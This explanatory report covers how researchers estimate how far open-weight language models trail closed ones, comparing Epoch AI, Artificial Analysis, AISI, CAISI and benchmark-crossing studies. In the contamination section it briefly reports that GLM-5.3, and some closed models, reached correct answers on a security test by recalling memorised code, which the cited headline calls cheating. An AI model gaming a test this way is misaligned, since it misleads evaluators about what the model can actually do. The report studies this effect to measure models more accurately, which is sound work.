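# How far open-weight and rival AI models trail the best closed models: methods and estimates, 2023–2026

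## What it means for a model to be months behind

An open-weight large language model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output, so that anyone can download and run it. A closed model is available only through services its developer controls, such as a chat website or a paid programming interface. For most of the time since 2023, the best closed models have scored higher on tests than the best open-weight ones. Research groups, companies and government bodies have tried to estimate the gap, usually in months. If an open-weight model released in June performs like the best closed model of the previous December, it is six months behind.

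### Open-weight and closed models

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) gives stricter definitions. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes), a full description of its architecture, and enough code to compute the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations of a text. A closed model takes in text through an interface and returns text produced by a hidden procedure, which may involve more than one language model and further steps before and after. A closed model's test score therefore measures the whole service, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the score is due to the model itself.

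Anyone can obtain the parameters of open-weight models, but these models have different licences. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a public database of AI models, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B as unrestricted, DeepSeek-V3 as restricted in use and Mistral Large 2 as non-commercial.

The main followers have changed. In mid-2024 Meta led the open-weight developers with Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI rated level with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Since then the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (GLM), have taken the lead. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy paper that argues for more American releases, calls Chinese labs the global default for open-weight AI. It adds that the leading American labs keep even their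 older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

Some companies release both open-weight and closed models. In Epoch AI's database, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is available only through an interface, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b of August 2025 has open weights, and Meta's Muse Spark of April 2026 is closed. Closed models can also trail other closed models. xAI or Meta may reach a score months after OpenAI, Anthropic or Google did, and that lag is calculated the same way.

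Security agencies want to know how long the lag is because once a model's weights are released, the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare before capabilities now found only in closed systems become available without the same safeguards. Buyers also care about the lag because, as the newsletter Interconnects points out, costs fall steeply once an openly licensed model can do a given task.

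### Lag and score gap

A lag is the number of months between one model reaching a level of capability and a later model reaching it. A frontier is the best score any model in a stated group has reached by a given date, so there is a closed frontier and an open-weight frontier. Each rises in steps, when a new release beats the record, and never falls. A score gap is the difference in score between two models, or between two frontiers, on the same date. On a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, the lag is a horizontal distance and the score gap is a vertical one.

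This table uses invented models, dates and scores.

| Invented model | Kind | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | closed | 1 January, year 1 | 100 |
| B | closed | 1 May, year 1 | 110 |
| P | open-weight | 1 June, year 1 | 100 |
| C | closed | 1 September, year 1 | 120 |
| Q | open-weight | 1 December, year 1 | 110 |
| D | closed | 1 January, year 2 | 130 |
| R | open-weight | 1 March, year 2 | 120 |

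Q comes out on 1 December with a score of 110. The first closed model to score at least 110 was B, on 1 May, so Q's lag is seven months. The best closed model on 1 December is C, with 120, so the score gap is 10 points. Likewise, P has a lag of five months at release and R a lag of six, each with a score gap of 10 points.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), an online chart based on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combined score from many tests), states this rule as the formula gap = D − T, where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points in June 2026, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had scored 60, so the score gap was 9 points.

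Because the frontier moves in steps, a small difference in score can change the lag a lot. If Q had scored 111, the first closed model to match it would be C, and the lag would be three months instead of seven. The uncertainty in real scores is larger than this difference. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model's capability across many tests, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with a confidence interval of about 148 to 159.

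For this reason, some studies accept near-ties. For its estimate covering January to May 2026, Epoch AI looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open-weight one. In the invented series, this rule gives Q a lag of three months even if it scores 110 points, because no closed model was significantly better than Q until C came out on 1 September. Epoch AI's average lag under this rule is four months, but it would be six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

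### Why the lag moves in jumps

Between open-weight releases, the lag grows by a day each day. On 1 June, the open-weight model P is five months behind, because it matches the level that the closed model A reached in January. On 30 November, P is still the best open-weight model, and the lag has grown to eleven months. The release of Q the next day cuts it to seven. The score gap changes only when somebody releases a better model, so it stays at 20 points from 1 September to the end of November, while the lag grows from eight months to eleven.

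Two estimates of a lag made a month apart can differ by a month even if no model's capability has changed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives an example from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models with the same score, but the lag had grown to 93 days.

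A model's lag at release also differs from the average lag over a period. The three invented open-weight models have lags of five, seven and six months at release, an average of six. Averaged over every day from 1 June to the following 1 March, the lag is a little more than eight months, because it grows after each release until the next one. Raschka gives lags at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, while Epoch AI's four months is a daily average. Some difference between these figures should therefore be expected even if the tests agree.

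### Looking back and looking forward

All the lags above are backward-looking. They start from the best open-weight model on a given day and measure how much earlier a closed model first reached its level. A forward-looking lag is the time open-weight models will take to match that day's best closed model.

The two lags can differ on the same date. When C comes out on 1 September of year 1, the backward-looking lag is eight months, because P is at the level A reached on 1 January. The forward-looking lag is six months, because R matches C on the following 1 March, but nobody could have known that on 1 September. No open-weight model has reached D's score of 130 by the end of the table, so D's forward-looking lag is already two months on 1 March and its final length is unknown.

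Defenders would like to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long it will be before others can download a model as capable as today's best closed one. At any given time, researchers can mostly measure only the backward-looking lag. AISI distinguished the two when it reported that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capability. The open-weight models it tested had matched closed models released up to February 2026, but AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether later open-weight models would replicate the larger jumps it saw in April in the closed models Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI.

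### Points and months

The same score gap means a shorter lag when the frontier moves faster. In the invented series, the closed models gain 10 points every four months. P comes out one month after B and scores 10 points below it, so its lag is five months, made up of the four months between A and B and the one month since B. If the closed models had gained 10 points every two months instead, an open-weight model in P's position would have a lag of three months. If the frontier rose smoothly, the lag would be the score gap divided by the frontier's speed, so a 10-point gap would be four months at 30 points a year and two months at 60.

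The lag in months can shrink without open-weight developers catching up. If closed models gain points faster than before, the same gap in points amounts to fewer months.

Epoch AI's comparisons show that similar gaps in ECI points can correspond to very different numbers of months. In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average gap of 7 points and likened it to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which came out less than four months apart. In May 2026, it found a gap of 8 points and likened it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Part of the contrast arises because the index's scores shifted between the two editions. The earlier table has o3 at about 144 and the later one has it at about 147, while GPT-5 is at or near 150 in both.

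One clear advantage of months is that they allow comparisons between indexes whose points are on different scales. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on its Intelligence Index at the end of April 2026. On the Progress Index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind the closed frontier in December. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a scale on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

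### The tests behind the scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that doctoral-level experts wrote. The lag varies with the benchmark. A 2024 report by Epoch AI found lags of 5 to 22 months depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Many groups therefore combine benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a weighted average in which knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for a quarter.

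A harness is the software, prompts, tools and token budget that testers use to run a model on a benchmark (tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes). CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai to test GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and found scores 5 to 10% lower without it. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other testers', and CAISI says the harness is the likely reason. Differences this large can move a model past a step in the frontier, just as a single extra point would move the invented Q.

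Some benchmarks are private, so developers cannot easily train on their questions. One example is CAISI's PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

A test is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. On OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 advanced school mathematics problems, CAISI measured 98.6% for GLM-5.2, 97.1% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 and 100% for GPT-5.5. A test can also be too hard to rank weaker models reliably. On the version of the Artificial Analysis index used in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, models from 2023 score so low that their order is partly noise.

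Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The company Irregular tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on open-source code in which testers had planted security flaws. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to the result, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so prior exposure can raise the scores of both open and closed models.

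### Methods and range of answers

Researchers estimate the lag in months in several ways. Epoch AI and Raschka measure it on indices that combine benchmarks. Others compare the dates when closed and open-weight models first reached a fixed score on a single benchmark. CAISI fits a statistical model to results from its own tests, and AISI and Epoch AI have made separate estimates for cyber capability. Another method compares the computing power used in training instead of test scores. Estimates for 2026 range from about two months to about ten, and they can differ even for a single model. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, about six on CAISI's general tests, and four to seven on AISI's cyber tests.

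## The lag on combined capability indices

No single benchmark distinguishes well among the models of 2023 and also among those of 2026, but an index that combines many benchmarks can cover the whole period. Epoch AI has estimated the open-weight lag twice with its own index, the ECI. Other estimates use the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. They differ from Epoch AI's partly because of the index and partly because of the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

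### How Epoch AI fits the ECI

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the ECI. The method resembles item response theory (IRT), which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. IRT estimates students' ability and the difficulty of the questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The ECI does the same with AI models in place of students and whole benchmarks in place of questions.

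Each model has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope a. Together they give the score the model should get on the benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. As capability increases, the expected score rises from near 0% to near 100% along an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. The slope parameter sets how steep the middle of the curve is.

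Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. For a model with an ECI of 150, the formula gives 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability, but over a narrower range.

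Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, some from Epoch AI's own test runs and the rest from outside sources. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Their software started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and calculated the scores these values implied. It then adjusted all the values together to minimize the squared differences between calculated and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The fit did not use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

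Combined indices use models with results on several benchmarks to place those benchmarks on a common scale. If the same models score 90% on one test and 40% on another, the fit gives the second test a higher difficulty. Researchers can then compare an old model that took only the easier test with a new one that took only the harder test.

The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or unit size, because adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this raw scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The ECI sets these two reference models at 130 and 150, so one raw unit is about 24 ECI points.

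Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 raw units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which converts to about 13 ECI points a year. More recently, Epoch AI estimated that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The ECI gives each model a single number, which describes most benchmark results fairly well. The formula explained an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The exceptions differ by developer. Anthropic's models did better than expected on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's did better on GeoBench. A developer that concentrates on coding may therefore be closer to the frontier in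 coding than its ECI suggests, and further away in other fields.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The ECI uses a model's average score on each benchmark, whereas standard IRT uses the answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any questions. Developers may also publish only their best results. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, its own test runs and independent leaderboards reduce this bias because they report both favorable and unfavorable results.

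Epoch AI refits all the scores together whenever it adds data, so an old model's score can change even if no one retests the model. The calculated lag between two models may therefore differ from one edition of the index to the next.

### Epoch AI's two estimates

| | October 2025 estimate | May 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2023 to October 2025 | 1 January to 28 May 2026 |
| Average lag | 3.5 months, reported as 3 | 4 months |
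| 90% interval for the lag | 1.1 to 5.3 months | none given |
| Average score gap | 7 points | 8 points |
| 90% interval for the gap | 0 to 14 points | 7 to 11 points |
| Lag averaged over | ECI levels | days |

For the October estimate, Epoch AI drew the two frontiers as lines on a chart and measured the horizontal distance between them at every ECI level where it could. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if their scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as catching up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126.

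In October, several open-weight models had too few results for a score. The highest-scoring open-weight model was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, at 139.6, more than 10 points below GPT-5. Epoch AI warned that the gap was probably smaller than it looked, and later scores support the warning. In the May 2026 edition, a July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B-A22B has 145.8 points, 4 below GPT-5. However, gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI had expected to beat DeepSeek-R1, scored slightly below it.

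For the May estimate, Epoch AI applied the near-tie rule from the previous section to the best open-weight model on each day of the period. To judge whether an earlier leader was significantly better, it used a bootstrap, which draws a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then refits the index. Repeating this many times gives each model a range of possible scores. An open-weight model counts as level with an earlier leader if it outscores that leader in at least 5% of the refits.

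This standard is lenient because the earlier leader can score higher in up to 95% of the refits and still count as matched.

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said the gap had widened slightly since October. The estimated lag rose from 3.5 months in October to four in May, but these figures do not establish that the gap widened. Four months is well inside the October interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The May figure is also an average over days, which includes the waiting time between releases, while the October figure is an average over levels, which does not. This change of method could account for the whole increase.

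### The lag of Kimi K2.6

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.60 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table. The table below lists some of the closed models that preceded it.

| Closed model | Release date | ECI | Months before Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | 5.0 |
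| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.72 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.89 | 2.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to reach Kimi K2.6's score of 151.60, so Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind at release. If it had scored two points lower, the first closed model to match it would have been GPT-5, and the lag would have been 8.4 months. If it had scored two points higher, the first match would have been GPT-5.2, and the lag would have been 4.3 months. Two points correspond to a small difference in benchmark results, since going from an ECI of 150 to 152 raises the expected score from 59% to 63% on WeirdML and from 72% to 80% on ARC-AGI.

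A lower score would change the lag more than a higher one would, because the closed frontier hardly moved between August and November 2025. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.2 points above GPT-5, and then Gemini 3 Pro raised the frontier by more than three points. An open-weight model that scores just above GPT-5 Pro has a lag of five months, while one just below GPT-5 has a lag of more than eight.

Kimi K2.6's confidence interval runs from 148.44 to 159.28. A score at the lower end would put it at least 8.4 months behind, while a score at the upper end would put it ahead of every closed model in the table released by 20 April, including GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.73.

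The lag is less uncertain, though, than this interval alone suggests. In the same table, GPT-5's interval is 146.38 to 157.62 and Gemini 3 Pro's is 150.79 to 161.36. All three intervals extend about three points below the model's score and about eight above it, probably because the scores of recent models tend to rise and fall together from one refit to the next. If Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both rise by five points, the lag stays the same. Epoch AI allows for this by comparing models within the same refit.

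Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian model, which gives a probability distribution for each capability and adjusts every draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. The new intervals show only the uncertainty in a model's position relative to these two. The interval for OpenAI's o3 was about ten points wide in May 2026 and is now about three. If Kimi K2.6's position is as certain as o3's, with an error of about 1.5 points either way, its lag is between 5.0 and 6.4 months, before allowing for errors in the closed models' scores. With an error of two points, the range is 4.3 to 8.4 months.

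### Why eight points became four months

Epoch AI's average lag of four months for 2026 seems too short for its 8-point score gap. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to rise 8 points. Epoch AI illustrates the gap with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out 8.5 months apart.

The matching rule explains most of the difference. Kimi K2.6 scored 1.9 points below Gemini 3 Pro and 2.1 below GPT-5.2. If gaps this small count as ties, the first closed models clearly ahead of Kimi K2.6 were those released on 5 February 2026, and its lag at release falls from 5.0 months to 2.4. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, was released on 27 January 2026 and scored 148.2 points. GPT-5, released 5.7 months earlier, scored 1.8 points more. If this also counts as a tie, the lag is measured from the release of Gemini 3 Pro instead and falls to 2.3 months.

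Epoch AI's average lag of six months without ties is close to the seven months implied by the score gap and the rate at which frontier scores rise. Rounding and the frontier's uneven steps could account for the one-month difference.

The comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 overstates the discrepancy. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 157.7 points on 5 March 2026, 6.9 months after GPT-5. GPT-5.5 came seven weeks later and scored only half a point higher, so using it as the end point adds seven weeks to the interval.

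The October 2025 estimate has the same problem. The area between two frontier lines equals the average score gap multiplied by the length of the period, and also the average lag multiplied by the range of scores. Dividing the average gap by the average lag should therefore give roughly the speed of the frontier. The October 2025 figures, a gap of 7 points and a lag of 3.5 months, imply a speed of 24 points a year. But the frontier rose by only about 10 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023, at 126 points, and GPT-5 in August 2025, at 150. At that speed, a 7-point gap corresponds to a lag of about eight months.

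This calculation is rough, because the two lines start and end at different points and the interval for the score gap is 0 to 14 points. But it suggests that counting ties shortened the lag for 2023 to 2025 by more than half. Epoch AI gave no strict figure for that period to compare it with.

Counting ties also makes the lag shorter when scores are less certain, because more of them count as ties. An open-weight model with few benchmark results can seem closer to the frontier simply because its score is uncertain. If the narrower intervals of the Bayesian version also mean smaller errors in the differences between models, Epoch AI's tie rule would now give a longer lag for the same models.

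The six-month figure estimates how long ago a closed model reached the level of the best open-weight model, while the four-month figure is how long ago closed models pulled far enough ahead for benchmark results to show the difference reliably. The six-month figure is therefore the appropriate one for judging how old an open-weight model's capability is. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger by either measure, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading developers do not always release their best models.

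### The Artificial Analysis series

The chart *How far behind is open-source AI?*, posted under the account name yaroslavvb, gives lags at release and does not count near-ties. It covers 324 open-weight models up to 17 June 2026, 23 of which set a record.

The longest lag is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3, which matched Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in December 2024. The shortest is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched Claude Sonnet 4.6. GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model when the chart appeared, was 3.4 months behind. The series seems to show open-weight developers catching up quickly after 2024.

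The ECI does not show the same pattern. DeepSeek V3 scores 133.1 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table. The first closed models to score higher were o1-mini and o1-preview, released in September 2024, so V3's lag is about three and a half months under the same strict rule. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was 1.1 months behind o1. Kimi K2.6 had a lag of 5.0 months in April 2026. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that the lag has fallen since 2024.

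The chart uses version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index for models of every date, so a model from 2023 is scored on tests chosen for the models of 2026. This keeps the tests and the scale the same throughout the series. But the scores of old models crowd together near the bottom, where a few lucky answers can reverse the order of two models and change the estimated lag by several months.

The re-scored index ranks Solar Mini, a small early model, above Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 2-70B and Qwen-72B, all stronger open-weight models of the same period, so the chart omits Solar Mini. The 9.8-month lag for DeepSeek V3 may have a similar cause. On the re-scored index, Claude 3 Opus already matches DeepSeek V3, whereas the October 2025 edition of the ECI puts DeepSeek V3 more than five points higher. The ECI keeps results from older, easier benchmarks, which can still separate the models of 2024.

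Re-scoring old models on today's tests also changes what the lag measures. These tests cover skills such as using a computer terminal, which developers may not have aimed for in 2024. A long lag for an old open-weight model then means closed models had those skills earlier, even if the model scored close to them on the tests of the time.

Floor effects cannot explain the short lags of 2026, when models score well above the bottom. These lags depend on how each index ranks the closed models. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag of 2.2 months is measured from the February 2026 release of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first closed model to reach its score. On the ECI, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, released in November and December 2025, both score about a point higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had exactly the ECI of Claude Sonnet 4.6, its lag would be about five months.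 Comparisons for GLM-5.2 differ in a similar way. The US evaluators at CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, while the chart matches it to GPT-5.4, which came out three months after GPT-5.2.

The most recent estimates also depend on the measure. Raschka's estimate of a 64-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 is based on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work through October 2026, has no general ECI estimate later than May. It includes two later results, which put open-weight models six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability and about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Each result covers a single field, so they do not show whether the general lag has changed since May.

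### AISI's range of four to eight months

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, used outside data to put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. The lag was four months on version 2.2 of the Artificial Analysis index, which combined eight benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and the use of several languages. It was eight months on tasks from METR, a non-profit organisation. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

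For each frontier closed model, AISI counted the months until the first open model matched or passed it. Some closed models still had no match in the third quarter of 2025, so an average of completed lags leaves them out. If those models take unusually long to match, the four-month estimate will prove too short. For the METR tasks, AISI describes eight months as an upper bound.

AISI suggests two reasons why the lag is longer on METR's tasks. Developers outside the lead may tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, such as those in the Artificial Analysis index, or open models may have more trouble than closed ones with long, multi-step tasks. The four-month estimate is too short if the first explanation is right, but under the second, both estimates can be correct because they cover different kinds of work.

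The ECI provides some evidence that general scores and time horizons move together. Ho and colleagues used models' capability scores to predict their time horizons, explaining 85% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. When the ECI came out, Epoch AI found that a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, the 8-point gap of early 2026 means that the best closed models could complete tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models. But this relationship was estimated from all the models together. If open-weight models do worse on long tasks than expected from their general scores, as AISI suspects, the real difference is larger.

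AISI's data show that the gap narrowed over the year and a half to January 2025. After that, the size of the gap depends on the tests used, and AISI says it is uncertain how the gap will change.

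## The lag between first crossings of benchmark scores

Open-weight models may be close behind in some fields and far behind in others, and a combined index averages over these differences. To see them, several researchers have measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores on individual benchmarks.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Researchers choose threshold scores on a benchmark, for example 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out on 12 September 2024 and passed new thresholds on several benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 passed several of the same thresholds when it came out on 20 January 2025, so the lag at each of those was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

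The table below applies the method to scores that Epoch AI measured on GPQA Diamond, the test of doctoral-level science questions. It covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. If an open-weight model from another developer passed one of these thresholds earlier, the lag at that threshold was shorter than the table shows.

| Threshold | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag in months |
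|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Claude 2, 11 July 2023 | Llama 3-70B, 18 April 2024 | 9.3 |
| 40% | GPT-4 Turbo, 6 November 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, 7 May 2024 | 6.0 |
| 45% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 15 February 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B, 23 July 2024 | 5.2 |
| 50% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B, 23 July 2024 | 1.1 |

Llama 3.1-405B scored 51% and passed two thresholds on the same day, with lags of 5.2 and 1.1 months. The previous section calculated lags at release from the open-weight model's own score, which here would give only the 1.1-month lag. The threshold method includes both lags, so it gives a longer average whenever an open-weight model makes a large jump.

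The lag of 1.1 months would have been 2.3 months if GPT-4o had scored one percentage point higher in May 2024, because it would then have reached the 50% threshold that month. It scored 49%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Researchers who use this method therefore need many thresholds on many benchmarks to calculate a meaningful average.

### From GPT-4 to o1

In an early estimate from benchmark scores, published in November 2024, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones. TIME reported that month that its researchers had analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018, using training compute and tests of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Llama 3.1-405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. *Beyond the Binary* reports that the lag ranged from 5 to 22 months across tasks and that Epoch AI expected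 it to shrink rapidly.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, show the same 16-month lag. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) lists GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 86.5%, and the version of Llama 3.1-405B trained to follow instructions, released in July 2024, at 87.3%. The base version, without that extra training, scored 85.2%, below GPT-4. At a threshold of 80%, the lag is 13 months, because the instruction-trained Llama 3-70B scored 82% in April 2024.

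Closed models had barely improved on MMLU in the meantime. GPT-4o scored 88.7% in May 2024, 2.2 points more than GPT-4 had 14 months earlier. Llama 3.1-405B, which scored 87.3%, was therefore 16 months behind GPT-4 but only about two months behind GPT-4o. This helps to explain how Epoch AI could report a lag of about a year in 2024, although its later index rated Llama 3.1-405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released one month earlier. The 2024 figure measures how long only closed models performed at GPT-4's level.

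In an early-2025 comparison, Epoch AI found that o1 scored 20 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond than Microsoft's Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard school competition problems, the difference was 29 points.

The first of these score gaps, 20 points, would correspond to a lag of 13 months if the frontier had moved at its earlier speed. Between July 2023 and October 2024, the best GPQA Diamond score among Anthropic's models rose from 35% to 58%, or about 18 points a year. But most of the 20-point lead was new. Phi-4 was the best downloadable model, so it must have scored at least the 51% of Llama 3.1-405B. That put it at most 7 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. The other 13 points or more came from reasoning models, which OpenAI had first released in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview on some benchmarks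 within weeks of Phi-4's release.

### Seventeen benchmarks, 2023 to 2026

*How far behind are open models?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026 by people who also run the WeirdML benchmark, is the largest study of this kind. It collects about 110 lags from 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, mostly using data from Epoch AI. It plots each lag at the date the open-weight model passed the threshold and draws a smoothed trend for each group of benchmarks.

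The authors found that in May 2026 open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Both lags were shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and have grown since. They think this suggests, but does not prove, that the increase is real, because the two groups have no benchmark in common.

The lag on public benchmarks agrees with Epoch AI's general index, which gave four months for early 2026 with near-ties and six without them. The lag on private benchmarks is almost twice as long, possibly because developers can train on published questions. Subject matter may also contribute. Reasoning benchmarks had a clearly longer lag than the other subject categories, but all three are private, so the data cannot separate the two explanations.

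Few benchmarks have results for every important model. If the closed model that would have passed a threshold first was never tested, the lag is measured from a later model and looks too short. Missing the first open-weight model to pass has the opposite effect. The authors therefore judged whether the same two models would plausibly have been first if the benchmark had covered all the major ones, and rejected a crossing if a missing model would probably have changed the lag significantly. When the same pair of models was first at several thresholds on one benchmark, they counted the pair once.

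Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements and wrote a justification for each, which the authors published with the code. The authors reviewed the judgements and overruled some, each time accepting a crossing that the model had rejected. They describe themselves as conservative in choosing benchmarks and more liberal in accepting marginal crossings on them. Others can check each decision, but the authors give no second estimate under stricter or looser rules, so the effect of these decisions on the estimated lag of 8 to 10 months is unknown.

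Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote the study's audit of where the scores came from. The table groups the benchmarks by its verdicts.

| Source of the scores | Public benchmarks | Private benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One independent tester ran every model in the same way | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons |
| Mostly so, with a reservation | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 |
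| Developers or other outsiders supplied many scores, or settings varied | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | none |

Developers' own figures therefore mainly affect the shorter, public estimate. They also affect the results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. Epoch AI's data had scores on it for almost no Chinese open-weight models, so the authors added five scores by hand from public or self-reported sources. All the open-weight crossings they used there come from those five scores.

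### Why the study counts backwards

To plot the trend, the paper dates each lag by its end, when the open-weight model came out. Using the start date would have made the most recent lags look misleadingly short. For example, if a closed model passed a threshold in January 2026, a study in May 2026 could include that lag only if an open-weight model had followed within about four months. Any longer lag would not have ended yet and would be missing from the data. AISI's four-month average from 2025 has this weakness.

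Lags sorted by end date are all complete, whether they began two months earlier or twenty. Lags that ended in May 2026 are therefore comparable with those that ended in January 2025.

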